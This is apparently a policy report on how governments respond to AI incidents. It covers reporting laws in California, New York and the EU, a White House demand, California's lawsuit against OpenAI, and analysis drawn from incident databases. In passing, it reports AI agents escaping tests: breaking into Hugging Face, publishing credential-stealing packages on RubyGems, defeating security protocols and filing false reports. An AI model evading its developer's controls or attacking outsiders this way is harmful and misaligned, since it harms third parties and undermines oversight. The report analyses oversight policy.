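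New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 aligned it closely with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of these incidents.

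Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". But the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI products, and it doesn't fit well when a model attacks someone. The only category that might apply to the break-in is serious harm to property, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

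The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that add "serious cybersecurity breaches", and a voluntary code that OpenAI signed also adds them. LawAI argues that both cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, but neither document binds a court. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that is not on the European market. The main model in the break-in was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, was also involved.

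OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office. This gave European regulators information that California's law had not required. The report does not show that OpenAI had a duty to make it, because companies can also report incidents voluntarily. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

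### The White House demand

The White House responded on 9 October, the day it learned of Anthropic's disclosure. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said in a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

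The statement cites Anthropic's incidents as proof that the task force was needed, but the task force already existed. AI chief executives had also signed an accord with President Trump in September that he has called "morally binding". The statement's demand has no statute or penalty behind it, so it is closer to guidance than to a rule. It sets no deadline apart from "immediately" and does not define an incident. Anthropic took one to two weeks to report what it had found, and the statement does not make clear whether that was too long.

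Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, nevertheless calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force held its first formal meeting six days later. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other problems. This system could matter more than the October statement if companies use it.

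### California's order and lawsuit

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* of 18 September (State of California, 2026) also cites incidents, referring to AI agents working "at times independently and at times collectively, to defeat security protocols". It directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of the incidents that companies must report. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order also revives parts of SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down.

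Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Audits might have exposed weak monitoring beforehand. A kill switch would probably have helped less, because OpenAI didn't realise where the attack came from until after Hugging Face had ended it.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Because SB 53 did not apply, he relied on older, more general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

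California's complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

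The claim that OpenAI misled the public looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare OpenAI's promises with its records. For the nuisance claim, a judge would have to accept that private tests threatened the general public, though the known damage was to a few companies.

The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. But the state's request for a court order is probably more important, since an order could require OpenAI to change how it runs its tests. Unless the two sides settle first, the case could also reveal the internal records that the outside investigators agreed not to examine.

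### Bills and international proposals

Much of the other legislation was already under way. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists laws on the most capable models in California, New York and Illinois. California and New York acted before 2026, and California's SB 53 inspired the Illinois law, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports that the federal government has actively opposed such state rules.

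Two proposals followed the break-in, but both are much broader and neither is mainly a remedy for agents that escape from tests. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to *Reason*'s *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It has not become law. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" between nations that would cover human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), warns of AI that improves itself without human direction. The incidents may have made both proposals more timely.

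More narrowly, OpenAI has proposed common global standards for incident reporting. LawAI suggests that the European system could be a starting point, since the AI Act allows European regulators to share what they learn with their American counterparts.

### The dispute over warning shots

In debates about AI safety, a "warning shot" is an incident that reveals a serious danger before it causes a catastrophe. Some people expect warning shots to create the political will for strong rules. They argue that voters and politicians seldom make sacrifices to prevent a harm they have never seen, and that a visible failure makes the harm real to them, as Chernobyl did for nuclear accidents. Others expect people to misread the incidents, get used to them or exploit them for other purposes.

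Some evidence supports the optimistic view. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling the risks behind it "hypothetical". Those risks are harder to call hypothetical now, and Newsom has since revived parts of the bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. Reversals by people who opposed rules are better evidence of an effect than new statements from people who always wanted them.

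None of this has yet produced a strong rule. In Herweg's terms, the agenda window has opened, but hardly anything has passed through the decision window. The delay is weak evidence against the optimists, because California's legislature had only about six weeks left in its session when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A bigger obstacle may be that the victim was another AI company and few people outside the industry lost anything. A similar attack on a hospital or an airport would have fitted Birkland's definition of a focusing event better.

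Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company had "released an experimental artificial intelligence model", but OpenAI had kept the main model inside the company. This small error matters because a rule that applied only to released models would not cover a similar incident.

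A rule can also fit one incident too closely. OpenAI wants companies to monitor for conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and expose the outsider's confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would not cover visa applications on a public form or a false tip to the police. LawAI proposes that companies report a broader list of events, whether or not anyone was harmed. The list includes any attack by a model, any case of a model getting around its developer's controls, near misses, and anything else the company considers important to public safety. This would produce more reports, some of them trivial, but it would not depend on guessing what the next incident will look like.

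It is too early to say whether people are getting used to these events. Companies have disclosed more and more of them, and OpenAI's argument that every major lab has the same problem could make them seem normal. The same argument could equally support rules that apply to every lab. Official responses became stronger between July and November, so there is no sign of fatigue yet, but Downs's cycle usually takes longer than five months.

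Several parties had other reasons to use the incidents. OpenAI may prefer rules that it helped to write and that its competitors must also follow. Wiener was running for Congress when he said that events had proved him right. The White House had been in conflict with Anthropic since February, and it made its first public demand after Anthropic's visa applications, not after OpenAI's more serious break-in. An innocent explanation for that timing is that the visa applications involved a government system and the task force was new. Mixed motives do not make a rule bad, but they make it more important to compare each proposal with what the agents did.

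### What would show lasting change

Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to improve later policies. By that standard, the law failed its first important test, because the state learned of the break-in from OpenAI's announcement. The strongest evidence of change would therefore be an amended definition that covers such an event, followed by company reports filed under it. The Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards on 18 November (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but only the legislature can amend the statute.

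LawAI notes that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. A company could therefore file its report and comply fully with the law, and the state could still be unable to find out why the company's agents escaped. A power to compel records and testimony would resemble the one that made Australia's Robodebt inquiry effective.

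By the White House task force's deadline in February 2027, it will be clear whether its demand has gained a legal basis. In Europe, the AI Office may change its guidelines or act against a company that did not report. A judgment or a detailed settlement in the California lawsuit would bind OpenAI but not its competitors. No rule adopted after the Hugging Face break-in can count as a lasting change before July 2028.

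### Case record

This record is provisional. It leaves out the British institute's incident, which has led to published research but no known rule.

| Case record | Hugging Face break-in, measured from July 2026 | Anthropic's disclosure, measured from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First official response | Within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement: California's legislative hearing on 10 August | Within a day: the White House demand of 9 October |
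| First binding rule | None known for AI companies. California's order of September 2026 binds only state agencies | None |
| In force in December 2026 | SB 53 and the EU reporting duty, both older than the incident; California's order | The White House demand and the September accord, neither with known penalties |
| Evidence of enforcement | California's lawsuit, pending under older laws | None known |
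| Does the rule address the cause? | Not yet: SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and the EU duty concerns reporting, not containment | Slightly: the demand calls for "concrete safeguards" but does not specify any |

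## Do the rules address the failures that occur? Evidence from incident databases

California's officials learned of the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's announcement, because state law did not require the company to report it. Most other AI failures also become known through publicity. Volunteers and software collect news stories about them in public databases, and comparing these with the rules governments have adopted gives a rough idea of which failures the rules miss. The comparison is likely to overlook failures that journalists never cover, because legislators and databases both depend on the news.

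### How the databases gather and sort incidents

Anyone can send a news report to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors check it and either attach it to an existing incident or open a new one. The database held 962 incidents in March 2025, 1,200 in October 2025, and 1,365 in the copy used by Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. Editors also add older events, so this growth doesn't measure the number of new failures. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most submitters had sent a single report, while a handful had sent hundreds. One of these prolific submitters stopped looking for coverage of an incident when new articles added nothing or when time ran out.

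The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor instead uses a commercial service that automatically scans news from around the world, groups the stories into incidents and labels the harms (Ledford, 2025, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*). Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, counted about 20 entries a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. The monthly count peaked at 844 in early 2024, more than the AI Incident Database had collected in total by August 2024. The monitor also includes hazards, and Ledford found that about a quarter of its entries concerned a future threat.

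Two other collections are widely used. The AIAAIC Repository, which volunteers and editors maintain, covers controversies as well as incidents. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts incidents by cause and by seven broad areas of harm.

The main categories depend on the database. In the AI Incident Database, Richards and colleagues found that 39 percent of incidents harmed members of the public going about ordinary life, 35 percent harmed users of a system and 34 percent harmed vulnerable people, with some incidents in more than one group. Lupo (2023) reports in *Risky Artificial Intelligence* that the largest categories in the AIAAIC Repository in 2022 were unreliable systems (18.6 percent), privacy (17.7 percent) and discrimination (12.2 percent). The AI Incident Database has several sets of categories, but none has been applied to every record,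 as Sidhu and colleagues note.

A harm without its own category is hard to find in an incident database. Ledford looked for incidents in which AI had harmed workers, but the AI Incident Database had no filter for them. Searches for words such as "hiring" and "workplace" returned more than 120 incidents, of which only 57 were relevant. A legislative aide with little time would probably have given up on the search.

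### Why the counts mislead

Suppose that in one year driverless cars are involved in 1,000 incidents and a benefits system makes 50,000 errors. Journalists cover one in ten of the car incidents, which happen on public streets, but only one in 1,000 of the benefit errors, which people learn about from private letters. A database built from the news then contains 100 car incidents and 50 benefit errors, so car incidents appear twice as common as benefit errors even though the errors are 50 times as common.

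If both reporting rates were known, the true figures could be calculated by division (100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 and 50 ÷ 0.001 = 50,000). For real incidents nobody knows the rates, and a small mistake about a low rate changes the estimate greatly. If journalists cover one benefit error in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000, the same 50 entries represent 100,000 errors rather than 50,000.

The choice of what counts as one incident adds to the problem. If editors record a scheme like Robodebt as one incident, its 450,000 or more wrongful debts count the same as one car hitting a pole. Sidhu and colleagues list this as one of the field's unsolved problems.

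Trends in incident counts are no easier to interpret than totals. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that counts can rise because a technology has become more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists have become more interested in it. Health agencies have the same difficulty when reported cases of a disease rise along with the number of tests.

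California requires companies that test driverless cars to report collisions and miles driven, so its records can be used to check the database. Abraham and colleagues compared those records with the database's 75 driverless car incidents. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20. Some mismatch is unsurprising because the database includes Tesla crashes and crashes in other states. Still, someone relying on the news alone would have learned very little about whether California's driverless cars were becoming safer.

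The same study examined 296 deepfake incidents. The raw count rose sharply in 2023, but after the researchers adjusted for public interest and the availability of software, the lasting rise seemed to begin in March 2022. That date is uncertain because they measured availability by how many programmers had bookmarked eight software projects, which is a poor measure of how many people used them.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone cannot determine how serious a type of incident has become. They propose that panels of experts use the data to place each type in one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. They tried this for driverless cars and picked out sensible turning points from the database's reports, such as Cruise entering and leaving California. However, they already knew the industry's history, so this was an easy test.

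A careless judgement can spread quickly. In early 2026, an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Which incidents drew a response

In 2023, the database's editors began to tag reports that contained a response to an incident. Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents and their 4,743 news reports, and found 163 tagged reports covering 48 incidents. The editors had meant to collect official statements from the companies or agencies responsible, but only five of the 163 reports were such statements, including Google's acknowledgement of Gemini's inaccurate pictures. Most of the others recorded what victims, parents or legislators did, or quoted a spokesperson contacted by a journalist. The count of 48 incidents is therefore a poor measure of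 how often governments act.

The researchers did not build a statistical model to predict responses. They compared the incidents that had one with the database as a whole, and two differences stood out:

- **Nobody identifiable was responsible.** Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with a response. About 80 percent of these anonymous incidents involved deepfakes.
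- **One organisation both built and ran the system.** These incidents made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of those with a response.

The first difference is between about 14 of the 48 incidents and an expected four or five, which is too large to put down to chance. The second is between about 16 and an expected 22, which chance could explain.

Richards and colleagues suggest that people demand new laws most loudly when they have nobody to hold responsible. For instance, the incident involving fake nudes at Westfield High School has 21 tagged responses, including letters from parents and a promise of state legislation. This fits the rapid spread of deepfake laws. But the editors started tagging responses in the same year that deepfake incidents surged, so the pattern may only reflect what was in the news when they started looking.

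Who is harmed may also matter. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to users in 2016, but when a later Microsoft incident harmed an organisation, the company opened an investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on only two incidents. They also found just one response among incidents where a known company's system, run by a government body, had harmed the public. That response concerned Detroit's new rules on facial recognition.

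### Were safeguards working when systems failed?

Mumtaz and colleagues asked whether the safeguards that regulators rely on were in place when AI systems failed. They studied 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, impersonation and other deliberate misuse. They used software to search news reports of the incidents for words suggesting that someone had carried out each of nine duties. The duties came from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

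In 77.1 percent of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on sale. Among the incidents serious enough to need reporting under the Act, 82.9 percent showed no sign of a report. Evidence that anyone had assessed the risks to personal data appeared in only 0.4 percent.

These figures do not show that companies broke the law. A journalist who writes about a faulty hiring tool has little reason to mention a data protection assessment, even if the company did one. The AI Act's high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026, after most of these incidents happened, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. For data protection law, Mumtaz and colleagues classified 92 percent of the relevant incidents as having too little evidence to judge.

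In 57.5 percent of incidents, the reports described someone recalling, suspending or withdrawing a system. This figure is more trustworthy than the others because journalists are likely to mention such actions. Most of these withdrawals came after the harm and under outside pressure, so exposure often gets a faulty system taken out of use.

In the study, companies' own monitoring detected 24 of the incidents, and outsiders detected the other 456. Of the 24, 87.5 percent showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 percent of the rest. But the researchers used how an incident came to light as one of their signs of monitoring, so much of this gap follows from their method. They also acknowledge that the database may miss faults that companies find and fix quietly.

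### Where rules cluster and where they are missing

No database gives a current share for every kind of failure in the eight cases, so the table below combines several databases. The shares can't be added up because they overlap and come from different years. The share for driverless cars is a range because the count of 75 incidents ends in February 2025, between the dates of two known totals for the database (721 in August 2024 and 962 in March 2025).

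| Failure | Share of recorded incidents | Laws and other binding rules | Duties in government AI contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | About 25% (Abraham and colleagues, 2025 data) | At least 46 US states, the Take It Down Act and an EU ban, all for sexual images | None |
| Driverless cars | 8–10% (Abraham and colleagues, 2025 data) | Federal crash reporting; California permits | None |
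| Facial recognition | 8% (Lupo, 2022 data) | More than 20 local bans; limits on use in Detroit and elsewhere | None |
| Companion chatbots | Unknown; chatbots of all kinds were 2% before ChatGPT (Lupo) | 12 US states, nine of them from 2027 | None |
| Government decisions, including welfare | Just over 20% for all government uses (Lupo, 2022 data) | Australia's Ombudsman law; Dutch benefit rules | Human oversight, in optional EU clauses |
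| Unreliable output | 19% (Lupo, 2022 data) | A US order that binds federal agencies | Efforts towards accuracy (US); checks on output (Australia) |
| Privacy | 18% (Lupo, 2022 data) | Mostly older privacy laws | Limits on the use of government data; bans on some suppliers |
| Discrimination | 12% (Lupo, 2022 data) | No new law in the eight cases | Government tests for bias (US) |
| Harm to workers | 8% (Ledford, 2024 data) | None in the eight cases | None |
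| Agents that evade controls | Unknown | Reporting duties in California and the EU, older than the 2026 incidents | None specific |

New laws mostly address harms that are easy to grasp from one picture or story, such as a fake nude, a crash or the death of a teenager. The terms in government contracts mostly cover data and accuracy, because a government writes them to protect itself as a customer. Neither does much for someone whose employer's software sets an impossible schedule, or whose benefit claim fails for reasons no official can explain.

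Lupo found a similar gap in earlier rules. Government was the second-largest sector for incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, and police accounted for about 40 percent of those incidents. Yet only two of 108 ethical guidelines on AI dealt with public administration. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered this area much better, since its list of high-risk uses included decisions about eligibility for public services.

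The table is a weak guide to how much protection people have. It counts rules without measuring their effect, and 46 state laws against sharing images may do less than one well-enforced federal order. Its rules come mainly from prominent cases, so it leaves out laws that nobody linked to one. It also leaves out most older, general laws. Fraud was illegal long before deepfakes, so the lack of a specific law on deepfake scams may not be a gap.

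A close match between recorded incidents and laws would also prove little, since news coverage increases both. Mismatches are more informative. For example, unreliable output was the largest category in the AIAAIC Repository, so low publicity alone cannot explain the lack of new laws about it.

### Do reactive rules chase vivid harms?

Critics of reactive rules can argue that governments spend their limited time on whatever is most shocking. Luca and colleagues found that mass shootings prompt far more bills per death than ordinary gun homicides, which supports this argument. In the example above, a legislature that followed the database would regulate the cars before addressing the benefit errors that affected 50,000 people.

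The bias could also reinforce itself. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a regulator that receives more reports about AI than it can handle. When the regulator handled the highest-priority reports first, it addressed more of the severe risks experts had found but neglected widespread problems ordinary users had reported. Users then had less reason to report, which made their problems look even rarer. The researchers chose the reporting rates and built in the feedback, so the simulation illustrates how such a bias could grow but is not evidence that it does.

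Lupo offers the most developed reply, arguing that complex technologies fail in ways nobody predicts, so regulators often learn what to regulate from accidents, and the resulting rules can apply far beyond the accident that prompted them. American road safety policy once concentrated on preventing collisions through better roads and drivers. In the late 1960s, when about 50,000 people were dying on the roads each year, the government began to accept that some crashes would happen and to require cars that protected the people inside. This moved some of the responsibility from drivers to manufacturers. In aviation, seven accidents that killed 1,460 people between 1976 and 2001 led to worldwide language standards for pilots and air traffic controllers.

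The 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, is an even closer parallel. After 167 people died, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation, whether or not it had ever had a fire. California now requires the same kind of document from driverless car companies.

These are success stories, and the evidence on natural hazards showed that disasters do not generally lead to better policy. In Lupo's examples, investigators had worked out why people died, and the new rule covered everyone who ran the same risk. Without those conditions, a rule can end up covering only the kind of incident that prompted it. Seven years after the first deepfake law, most such laws still punish only the person who made or shared the image.

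The federal crash-reporting order is the best example in AI of a broad duty that arose from visible harm. It also covers minor crashes, which is how regulators noticed the problems with Avride's cars. Visible harms therefore seem a reasonable place for regulation to start, provided the first rule also requires companies to report failures that nobody would otherwise see.

### How a reporting system could correct the bias

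In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices that designers of such systems must make. The last column below shows how these choices apply to the biases in news-based databases.

| Choice | Options | What it could correct |
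|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Concealment, if the goal is learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Harms that journalists never hear about |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Wrongful debts and discrimination, which most safety systems exclude |
| How far the risk developed | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | Warnings in which nobody is hurt |
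| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Silence from companies that would rather not report |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Silence from employees who fear reprisals |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Repeated failures that nobody connects |

Collecting reports from a wider range of people would probably do the most to reveal hidden harms such as benefit errors. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a European poll of consumers who had problems with a product. Of those, 81 percent told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and only 10 percent told a public authority. If AI is similar, most complaints are already in the files of the company or agency that runs the system. Requiring these organizations to pass on the complaints, or at least count them, would reveal more than another public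 web form.

The types of incident a reporting system accepts matter just as much. A system that accepts only reports of physical danger would have excluded Robodebt, no matter how many victims reported it.

Near misses would add the most data. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 percent caused major harm. The incident involving Waymo's cars in the closed section of Route 101 was a near miss that served as a warning.

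Compulsory reporting can change behaviour as well as improve the data. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13 percent in states that closed this loophole. California's SB 53 has a comparable gap, because it does not require companies to report a loss of control that injures nobody.

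Wei and Heim warn that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, since people do not volunteer mistakes to an agency that might fine them. American aviation separates the two by letting pilots and other staff report problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. They have sent in more than two million reports since 1975. A railway scheme modeled on this one attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that a voluntary scheme would work as well for AI developers as it has for airlines, because AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details.

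By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specifically for general-purpose AI. Such duties would not cover a spreadsheet calculation like Robodebt's, however many people it harmed.

None of the seven choices provides data on how much people use a system, which Abraham and colleagues found missing almost everywhere. Without that data, even a complete list of incidents cannot show how risky a system is. Suppose the 1,000 car incidents happened over ten million trips and the 50,000 benefit errors over one million decisions. The risk would then be one in 10,000 for each trip and one in 20 for each decision. California already requires driverless car companies to report their mileage, and a benefits agency could publish its number of decisions without waiting for complaints.
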